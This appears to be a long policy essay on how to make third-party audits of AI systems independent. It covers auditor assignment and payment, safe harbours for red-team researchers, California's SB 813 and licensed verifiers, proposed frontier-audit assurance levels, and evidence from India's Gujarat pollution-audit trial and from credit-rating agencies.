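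Finally, the auditor's report would go into a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved applicants. The company could not hide a bad result or edit the report before its release, and regulators could use the findings to enforce the law. Someone would also need to repeat the audit. Facebook said it would stop discriminating in job and housing advertisements, and only repeated audits revealed that it had not.

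But publication can have unwanted effects. Restaurant hygiene grades in ten American jurisdictions were inflated and inconsistent, and grading took inspectors away from more serious hazards. A register of full findings would probably do less damage than one of simple grades, but would be harder for an ordinary tenant to use.

Some evidence from other industries supported each of these proposals, but nobody had tried the whole system on AI. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their survey is selective and that the parts may depend on each other. For instance, better access may help only if the auditor is independent.

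### Alternatives to the hired auditor

There are four main ways to stop the company from both choosing and paying its auditor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | A regulator | The company, at a set fee, or a common fund |
| Pooled levy | The company or a regulator | All companies in the industry, through the fund |
| Public audit | A public body, which uses its own staff | Taxpayers, the industry or both |
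| Uninvited audit | The researchers or journalists themselves | A university, a charity or a news organisation |

Assignment and pooled payment work best together. If companies pay into a shared fund for audits but still pick their own auditors, lenient auditors will continue to get the most work. If a regulator assigns the auditors but each company negotiates the fee, a company can still reward a lenient auditor by paying more. With both measures, an auditor's income from audits no longer depends on the company being audited, though the company might still offer the auditor consulting work later unless the rules forbid it.

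Laux also mentions a milder remedy from France, where companies must appoint two audit firms to work together. The company still chooses both, but it has to satisfy two firms instead of one, and smaller firms get a chance to enter the market.

The case for public auditors is strongest where a mistake could harm many people. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine audit systems in high-risk industries. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and checking was expensive. In nuclear power, officials help collect the cybersecurity evidence and judge it themselves. For radio devices, which are far more numerous and less dangerous, private auditors do both jobs under official supervision.

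Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to advanced AI and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially where testers need to see inside the model. Private auditors under public supervision could examine a developer's management and security. This division is sensible, and because few companies develop the most advanced models, officials would not have to conduct thousands of audits. The nine cases show how governments have divided the work, but the researchers did not directly measure the quality of the resulting audits.

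### What stops uninvited auditors

The fourth arrangement already exists and has produced some of the best-known findings in the field, including ProPublica's on COMPAS. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that conducts such audits, argues that "adversarial" auditors are less prone to capture and audit-washing because they have no contract with the company. Companies can still obstruct these auditors. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, Instagram threatened AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and Clearview AI subpoenaed campaigners who had investigated it.

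Chatbots are easier to close off than social media, because outside testers need an account and cannot see other people's conversations. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. The leading companies' terms of service generally prohibited users from trying to bypass a model's safeguards, which safety testers have to do. A company could close a tester's account without explanation.

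The researchers knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating its "visual plagiarism problem". Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on a credit card or email address make it difficult to open a new account.

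In the United States, a company could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over unauthorised access to a computer, or under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. When The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's tests of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. The Justice Department had announced in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers, but that policy did not prevent companies from suing, and research into bias or harmful advice does not clearly count as security research.

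These threats can affect research even if no company carries them out. Fellow researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they chose milder tests, avoided provocative images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal conversations, so they show that the fear is real but not how common it is, and they leave out anyone who was too worried to start.

### Legal protection and shared reporting

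Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises, which they call safe harbours. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Researchers would have to leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then withdraw its protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

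The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot hundreds of questions about self-harm to see whether it gives dangerous advice, and an automatic filter suspends the account. If a university had vetted the project beforehand, the company would know the account belonged to a legitimate researcher. Otherwise, the researcher could appeal through a transparent process, ideally with independent reviewers. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and in some places generating certain images is a crime whatever the purpose.

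In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting these protections. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, went further and asked lawmakers to require the protections if companies did not adopt them voluntarily.

Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others, but a researcher may tell only one developer, which has little reason to warn its competitors. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a proposal by 34 authors for a standard report and a central office to handle it. The report would identify the system and explain how to reproduce the flaw, ideally with a measure of how often it occurs. The office would send the report to every affected company and decide how long they should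 have to fix the flaw before it is made public.

A tool for sending such reports now exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The paper's own form has six required fields and can send one report to many developers, agencies and databases at once. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, but there are no results yet on whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

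### What developers have adopted

Klyman and colleagues found that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection at the time of the study. Several have adopted parts of the first proposal.

| Company | What it has offered | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal protection for some model safety research (2024); a public reward scheme for safety flaws (2026) | Uncertainty about which research the protection covers; the public scheme excludes jailbreaks |
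| Anthropic | Rewards for jailbreaks that expose dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons (2024) | Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Cohere | Permission to attack its models if researchers disclose flaws appropriately | No explicit legal promise |
| Google and Meta | Rewards and legal protection for security research, as of early 2025 | No equivalent protection for wider safety research |

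OpenAI made its change in direct response to an early draft of the safe harbour proposal. The reward scheme that OpenAI (2026) announced in March covers cases such as an attacker hijacking someone's AI agent to steal their data. Jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safeguards, qualify only in occasional private campaigns on particular harms.

Anthropic requires everyone in its model safety scheme to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In a published version of the policy for its separate security scheme, Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, the condition that Longpre and colleagues had objected to. These schemes reward useful work, but when the company sets the targets and restricts what researchers may say, the work is closer to quality assurance than to an uninvited audit.

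In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs reward schemes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour that comes closer to the original proposal. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The announcement named Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but did not name any AI developer that had adopted the safe harbour.

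OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also gave advice on FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations that helped design it have agreed to connect to it. A developer can receive reports through the tool without promising to fix the flaws or protect the people who report them.

### Can outsiders do the job?

One objection is that outsiders know too little. They usually cannot test a model before its release, and they may see a bad answer without learning whether the model, a filter or the website caused it. They also study the products they can access, so a less accessible one could escape their scrutiny altogether. Longpre and colleagues found that most independent testing focused on Meta's models, which researchers could download, and OpenAI's, which were popular and easy to use.

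Lack of access is a stronger objection to uninvited auditors than lack of skill. Outside researchers have found that safeguards can fail in less widely used languages, and that customers can remove them through a developer's own service for adapting models. Both findings were useful even to developers with large safety teams. Assigned auditors with a legal right of access could examine systems more closely, while uninvited ones could still investigate questions that no regulator had thought of.

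Developers reasonably worry about which outside evaluators to admit. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that OpenAI's Lama Ahmad told a 2024 workshop there was no clear framework for judging which evaluators were trustworthy, and on what subjects. Accreditation could help. It matters most for the technical safe harbour, because someone planning a crime could pose as a researcher to keep an account open. The legal safe harbour carries less risk, because a court can examine the person's conduct afterwards and a criminal would gain no protection.

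Assignment has a different weakness, which is that an auditor guaranteed the next job has little reason to work hard on this one. An auditor hired by the company has to compete for work, although it may do so by being lenient. A regulator could counter this weakness of assignment by checking some of the audits and giving more work to the auditors who did them well. Stein and colleagues expect publicly appointed auditors to care about quality for this reason. A two-year trial in India also supports changing who pays, as environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common pool paid them.

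Frequent reassignment could leave auditors too little time to learn a company's systems, since an auditor might need months just to understand how a large platform handles its advertising data. Raji and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between bias and expertise. A regulator could assign an auditor for a fixed term of several years, long enough to learn the system, and then replace the auditor.

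Public bodies may be the hardest part of the plan to get right. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff to audit advanced AI. By comparison, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts. Laux doubted that regulators had the capacity to supervise all the platforms all the time. Understaffed officials tend to rely on the company's own evidence, as the US Food and Drug Administration has largely done with AI medical devices. Officials can also be captured, much as private auditors can, particularly if they hope to work for the companies later.

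An industry levy would reduce the shortage, and Stein and colleagues suggest combining it with public funds. Waiting periods before an official can join an audited company would make capture less likely. Even with both measures, a government may not want a strict auditor, and a legislature can cut the agency's budget or abolish it. This is a good reason to protect uninvited audits, such as Gender Shades, even where official testers exist.

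## The case for licensed private verifiers

A government that cannot hire hundreds of AI experts might still be able to supervise a few private organisations that can. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls this approach a regulatory market. The government decides how much risk the public should bear. Licensed private bodies then compete to work out how companies can stay within that limit and to check that they do. Hadfield proposed the idea for AI safety in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic.

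### How a regulatory market would work

In *Private Governance*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Hadfield explained the idea with the example of factory smoke. Under the oldest kind of regulation, the government tells every factory which filter to fit to its chimney. Under performance-based regulation, the government limits how much pollution may leave the chimney, and each factory decides how to comply. In a regulatory market, the government sets the same limit and also licenses firms that specialise in meeting it. Each factory must hire one of these firms, which writes the detailed rules and checks that the factory follows them. The firm must also show the government that its methods keep pollution under the limit, and it loses its licence if they don't.

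For example, the government might require driverless cars to crash less often than human drivers. One verifier might test the software by attacking it, another might inspect the training data, and a third might place its own staff inside the company. Nobody yet knows which method works best, and Hadfield expects competing verifiers to find out sooner than a legislature would.

Her co-guest, Andrew Freedman, co-founded Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea to American lawmakers. He previously ran Colorado's rollout of legal cannabis, where officials did not foresee the problems with edible products and had to change the rules as problems appeared. He expects AI to produce many more such surprises. A private verifier could change its tests within weeks, while a legislature might need years to amend a law.

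Hadfield also thinks companies would share more with a private verifier than with the government, because a contract can protect their secrets. Private verifiers could attract investment as well. She had spoken to non-profits that test models for developers, and they needed more resources for a job too big for "a few very virtuous people".

Parts of the scheme already exist, though Hadfield admits that no industry has the complete system. Underwriters Laboratories began by inspecting electrical exhibits at a world's fair for fire risks, and according to Freedman, governments took about a century to write its safety mark into law. Five countries, including the United States and Canada, share a list of approved certifiers for medical device factories, so a manufacturer that passes one audit can sell in all five.

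The argument is strongest where the government can measure the result. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles. If the cars that one verifier approves have 2 and the cars that another approves have 5, officials know whose licence to revoke. They could not compare verifiers this way on catastrophic risks. Suppose models approved by a lax verifier have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic, and models approved by a strict one have a 1 in 10,000 chance. There is about a 99% chance that neither verifier's models will have done so after ten years, leaving the two with identical records.

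Freedman accepted in the interview that some harms were too large for the system he was proposing. Fathom has since settled on two tiers. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026), it argued that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and that a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better.

### How Fathom's bill lost its liability shield

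Hadfield originally wanted the law to make companies hire a licensed regulator. But few organisations could do the work, so Fathom looked for a way to encourage companies to volunteer, and chose protection from lawsuits as the reward.

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged their property, the certificate would be a complete defence in court, except against a claim of intentional misconduct. Fathom published an open letter supporting the bill under the title *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025). Its signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

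Legislative staff were much less enthusiastic. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), they imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software developer liable. The staff also thought this liability shield would discourage companies from looking for faults, because a company that knew about a danger might seem to have caused the harm on purpose.

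The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. They saw no reason why victims should lose their claims if a certifier's standards were poor.

Hadfield argued in defence that lawsuits come too late. A court decides whether a company took reasonable care only after someone has been hurt, and only if that person can afford to sue. A verifier could settle the question before the product's release. This is a good argument for verification, but verification does not require a shield from lawsuits. The verifier could examine the product in advance, and the injured person could still sue if the verifier missed something.

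The bill's author gradually gave way on this point.

| Version of SB 813 | Who designates the verifiers? | What does their approval do in court? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | Defeats any claim for injury or damage except one for intentional misconduct |
| Amendments agreed in April 2025 | The attorney general | Creates a presumption that the developer took due care, which evidence can overturn |
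| Amendments proposed in July 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new commission | Counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case |

Under the April 2025 amendments, the pedestrian's family could have sued the developer but would have needed evidence of carelessness. The company running the cars would have lost its protection entirely. The bill still stalled that year, and Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that a new version would offer a different type of legal protection. By January 2026, according to the Senate's floor analysis, the bill had a new commission designate the verifiers, which it called independent verification organisations (IVOs). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the July amendments, which came close to what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could do anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813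 in September 2026, and the Office of Senator McNerney describes it as a voluntary framework.

Dropping the shield protects victims, but it also removes the main reason for a developer to pay for verification. TechNet, which opposed the bill throughout, complained in January 2026 that it lacked clear incentives. Fathom now emphasises customers' trust, clearer legal duties and easier access to insurance. These may be enough for a start-up that has to convince a bank its software is safe, but they are less likely to persuade a large developer whose customers are already buying.

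### Would Fathom become a verifier?

The Judiciary Committee's staff described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", the name then used for the certifying bodies. Fathom had told the staff that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify. The bill required the attorney general to designate at least one MRO. A coalition of campaign groups doubted whether any US organisation except Fathom could meet the requirements.

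The sponsor had a clear conflict of interest because it was helping to write the rules for a market it might enter. The bill made the conflict worse by letting applicants audit their own independence from the AI industry. In response, McNerney agreed that the attorney general would write conflict-of-interest rules covering certifiers' boards, donors and income from certification.

When the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, later asked whether Fathom saw itself as a private regulator, Freedman replied that it wanted to show "proofs of concept" and was giving small grants to technical partners. He said Fathom would remain a non-profit, supported by philanthropy, with no plan to own a stake in the business, but he did not rule out applying for a licence.

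Fathom also says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. This helps guard against developers' influence, but it doesn't address the coalition's concern, since a non-profit can also want the income and authority that come with certification.

### What *Frontier AI Auditing* would examine

SB 813 left the verifiers to decide how to examine a developer. Brundage and colleagues go into much more detail about audits of frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They sort the risks into four groups:

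- **Misuse:** someone uses the system to do harm, for example in a cyberattack.
- **Unintended behaviour:** the system gives false medical information, writes faulty code or pursues the wrong goal.
- **Information security:** someone steals the model or its users' data.
- **Social effects:** people become addicted to the system, or it encourages them to harm themselves.

For each group, the auditor would check whether the developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditor would examine the developer's computing hardware and management as well as its models.

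Readers also need to know how much an auditor has taken on trust, for example whether it simply accepted a developer's claim that its model refuses to help make biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose.

At level 1, the auditor tests the model but relies heavily on what the developer provides. The auditor's conclusion is mainly about the system tested. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI.

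At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the developer's statements and looks at risks across the company. For the weapons claim, the auditor might read the records of failed tests and interview the staff who approved the release. According to the paper, the leading developers should reach this level soon.

At level 3, the auditor would assume even less and assess all relevant systems, procedures and risks. For instance, the auditor might ask for proof that the tested model is the one customers use, instead of accepting the developer's word.

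At level 4, the auditor could rule out any developer deception serious enough to change the audit's conclusion. A developer that secretly kept a second, less restricted model would fail such an audit.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Brundage and colleagues want governments, charities and developers to pay for the research that would make these audits possible. The levels are still useful, because they make it harder for a developer to present a level 1 audit as proof that the whole company is safe. But the levels only describe how deeply the auditor looked, and a lenient auditor could look deeply and still excuse what it found.

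### Profit and independence

Brundage and colleagues would allow both for-profit and non-profit auditors because they want the number of auditors to grow quickly and do not want to depend entirely on governments having enough skill and staff. Developers already share secrets with commercial firms, including financial auditors and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

An auditor can have a financial interest in a developer by owning its shares or by earning a lot of money from it. Share ownership is easier to forbid. An auditor with no shares may still get half its revenue from one developer, which would be difficult to avoid in an industry with so few developers. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards that include compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the industry in either direction, and standard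 contract terms, which would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from a market for private audits, including the model testers METR and Apollo Research, the safety certification company UL Solutions, and Fathom. The paper's preference for private auditors therefore needs support from people who would not be selling audits. This conflict of interest is not a reason to dismiss the proposals, several of which would restrict the auditors themselves.

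### What the developers want

In 2024 Anthropic supported outside testing but thought it was too early to say what the rules should be. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the law to require such testing. In an essay that the Assembly committee quotes, he compared frontier models to aeroplanes and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. Qualified outsiders would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI systems doing AI research, which could make the other three worse.

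The framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would make developers answer to a government agency with the power to act on the results. Each large developer would regularly write a report on its overall risks and engage at least one independent evaluator to review it. The evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers could not have major conflicts of interest. The reviewers would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models, and question the developer, which would have to give reasonable answers. They would publish their review.

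Anthropic also wants governments to write standards for evaluators, consider licensing them, and provide public or pooled funding. These measures matter because the developer still engages the evaluator under the proposals, as summarized in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with federal safety requirements. It also proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models.

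At about the same time, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft law called the Great American AI Act. Fathom and the Assembly committee describe how it differs from the developers' plans.

| Question | Great American AI Act draft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer? | An IVO with a federal licence, twice a year | A qualified evaluator, possibly with a licence | An auditor the developer hires, once a year |
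| What does CAISI decide? | How safe a model must be | How safe a model must be | How auditors should do their work |
| What can the government do about a dangerous model? | Ask a court to stop it | Block or deter its release | Give advice |

Fathom considers OpenAI's version the weakest at separating the developer from its examiner, because auditors would not need a licence or have to meet government rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Fathom has a stake here, since licensing is central to its own proposal, but the criticism seems right. Under OpenAI's plan, two developers could each pass an audit using the approved method while meeting different safety standards, and officials could not stop the less safe one.

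Anthropic's plan would restrict developers more, including Anthropic itself. That makes it more credible as a safety proposal, though an established company may also be better able to afford expensive rules than a new competitor.

### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

A verifier needs customers, and the easiest way to win them may be to approve their products. The Judiciary Committee's staff warned that SB 813 could start a "race to the bottom" for this reason. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* identifies the same flaw in the wider IVO model, where developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Its criticism includes the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026 to succeed their draft.

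Labenz, who had briefly worked in financial services before the 2008 crisis, raised the objection to Hadfield by comparing verifiers to credit rating agencies, as Laux had done with platform auditors. Hadfield and Clark had considered this comparison in 2019. Hadfield said the government forced companies to get ratings before selling bonds, protected the agencies from liability for their mistakes, and never checked how well they did their job, whereas officials would oversee licensed verifiers.

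This explanation is reasonable, but the first version of SB 813 would have repeated much of what went wrong. The state would have made certificates extremely valuable by attaching the shield to them. The only penalty for a careless certifier would have been losing its designation, and the attorney general would have relied mainly on the certifier's annual report and its audit of itself.

Hadfield replied that the system is only as good as the government's ability to supervise it. Four safeguards could make that supervision effective.

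A verifier that expects to lose its business for approving an unsafe product has a strong reason to be careful. Both SB 813 in 2025 and the FRONTIER Act included the power to remove a verifier's licence. But the threat is believable only if other verifiers can take over the work, and Fathom itself thought few organisations could qualify. If one of three verifiers handled most of the industry, removing its licence could leave many developers without a verifier for months. Freedman hoped several states would license the same verifiers, so that if one state withdrew a licence, the others would investigate.

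A verifier that had to compensate victims for its negligence would lose money by being too lenient. AI Frontiers prefers to make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the mistake. Hadfield and Freedman doubt that insurers can price AI risks unless verifiers tell them what the risks are. Freedman added that an insurer might ignore a catastrophe so large that nobody would be left to claim. These objections weaken the case for relying on insurance alone, especially for the worst risks. But an insurer could hire a verifier, and it would want an honest assessment. Insurance also depends on developers being liable, so the liability shield in the original SB 813 would have undermined it.

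**Public or pooled funding.** Freedman suggested that officials check whether a verifier can afford to refuse certification. A verifier that would go bankrupt unless it approved four out of five developers will find a way to approve them. A common fund, like the one in the Indian trial, would remove this pressure. But Hadfield wants developers' fees to attract investment to the verification business, and a fund with a fixed budget might attract less.

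Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the American board that inspects financial auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Inspectors could repeat some of a verifier's tests and compare the results. This is the best answer for catastrophic risks because officials could discover that a verifier was careless before a disaster happened.

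Private verifiers are supposed to supply expertise that the government may lack, but without that expertise, officials may also be unable to tell a good examination of an AI developer from a bad one. The California Chamber of Commerce similarly argued that the seven members of SB 813's commission could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Supervising verifiers should still take fewer people than examining every product. Supervision is much easier where officials can count crashes than where they have to judge a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

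Payment poses a deeper problem for the theory, because verifiers assigned by a regulator and paid from a common fund would have less reason to be lenient but would no longer compete for developers' business. They could instead compete for the regulator's approval by finding faults that other verifiers missed. This would preserve the incentive Hadfield describes for verifiers to invent better tests, but it would look more like government contracting than a market.

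Each of these safeguards has a precedent in another industry, but nobody has tested them together on AI verifiers. In February 2026 Fathom ran a tabletop simulation of the system at a workshop in Paris, which it describes in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. Speakers there said that demand for independent checks was still too weak and that investors were hesitant. Virginia has ordered a study of the model. Connecticut has gone further, with a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not fully protect it. Because the pilot is voluntary, it may show whether companies will pay for verification without full legal protection, but a company that expects to fail can stay out.

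## Whether paid auditors report truthfully

Hadfield would let developers hire their own verifiers under government supervision, while Raji and colleagues prefer to have a regulator choose the auditor or a common fund pay. The choice between these proposals depends partly on how often auditors hide bad news from the public when they depend on the company they examine. The best evidence comes from other industries, where researchers could compare auditors' reports with the facts.

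Auditors who find a serious fault may play it down to protect their fee, their chance of being hired again or a larger consulting contract. Payment in advance, as in the pymetrics audit, removes only the first of these motives. Accountants have long defended consulting by arguing that it teaches them things about a company that improve their audits, a claim that Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange set out to test. That may be true, but the auditor still has a reason to protect the consulting contract.

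Auditors also face pressures that do not depend on who pays them. Individual auditors may hope to work for the developer one day, and the developer can withdraw access to unreleased models or internal records even from auditors it has never paid. Reforming fees may leave both pressures as strong as before.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

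On paper, these auditors already worked under many of the rules that reformers want for AI auditors. They needed relevant degrees and a certificate that the regulator renewed every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certificate for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant, would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

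Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

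| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Did anyone repeat the measurements? | Only at the end of the trial, at a sample of plants, without telling the auditors | Yes, for a random 20% of readings throughout |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year, when auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees |

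Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors under the new system knew how likely a recheck was, but the rechecks were unannounced.

The rechecks showed that auditors under the old system had largely made up their results. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the rechecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without attracting attention.

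Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings as within the limit 29 percentage points more often than rechecks showed. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once also reported fewer passing results at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

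The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how spread out the readings are). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which rarely cut off electricity or threatened closure for small violations but often did so when pollution was more than ten times the limit. The size of the average fall is less certain than the change in reporting, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

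### Which change did the work?

The trial cannot show which part of the new system made auditors more honest, because every plant in the new group got all the changes together. Separating the effects of assignment, central payment, rechecks and bonuses would have required several more groups, and 473 plants were too few for that.

Two findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy mattered, although neither comes from a randomised comparison. Reported pollution under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began, and did not jump under the old system. Auditors who had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too.

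The reforms may also work only in combination. Pooled payment does little if plants can still choose lenient auditors, and assigned auditors may still invent the numbers if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Without rechecks, an auditor can accept a higher fee and still not take the measurements. The Gujarat trial is therefore good evidence for the package of reforms, but it doesn't show that pooled payment alone would work.

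The state kept much of the package. In 2015 it introduced software that assigns auditors at random, so officials and auditors have no say in who examines which plant, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network. 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms* adds that the scheme set the fee in advance and had experts recheck the auditors' work.

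### Does a good reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of hired auditors can reply that companies also have a reason to avoid lenient auditors, because they gain little from a report that nobody believes. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the same economists, provides some evidence for this from Gujarat. It compared 17 audit firms that plants had hired under the old system. Fifteen of them underreported pollution on average, seven by a statistically significant amount, but the best were about right. The more accurate firms seemed to earn more, and their customers faced fewer costly penalties. The economists suspect that cleaner plants hired trustworthy auditors to signal to the regulator that they had little to hide. With only 17 firms, the differences in pay could easily be due to chance. But if the explanation is right, an honest auditor can survive in a corrupt market by serving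 companies that expect to pass. That would do little to improve the audits of companies that expect to fail.

Credit ratings offer a longer record. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, usually for a fee from the borrower. In *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*, Covitz and Harrison (2004) compared about 2,000 rating changes with bond prices to test whether investors anticipated downgrades as they would if agencies were protecting the borrowers who paid them. They concluded that agencies cared mainly about their reputations. Four years later, the financial crisis revealed badly inflated ratings on mortgage securities, which were a different and more complicated product.

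An older change in the credit rating industry gives a more direct test of whether it matters who pays. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Before 1974, Moody's gave the higher ratings. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

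Higher ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that agencies paid by borrowers became better at predicting defaults than those paid by investors. The suggested reason is that borrowers share private information with the agencies they hire. This is also a serious argument for letting AI developers hire their auditors, since a developer may show a hired auditor information it would withhold from others.

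But later evidence suggests that the agencies did favour their customers. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Under a 2005 loan to Walt Disney, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but one from A to A- would have cost it up to about $225,000 a year. An agency that cared only about accuracy would ignore this difference. Yet the agencies were about 26% less likely to downgrade a borrower in a given quarter when the cost of the downgrade was one standard deviation higher. The effect was stronger for more profitable customers.

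Herpfer and Maturana followed the same loans over time, so their result does not depend on comparing different kinds of borrower. They also found the effect after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles. The pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016, even though the two main agencies had settled with the US government over their pre-crisis conduct and promised to do better.

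Research on financial auditors is more mixed. In 2001 Reynolds and Francis found that large accounting firms were, if anything, stricter with their bigger clients, presumably to protect their reputations. *Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions* repeated the analysis with newer data and the fees companies actually paid. It found that auditors gave higher-paying companies more freedom in the accounting estimates that affect reported profits, but were no less likely to warn that those companies might fail.

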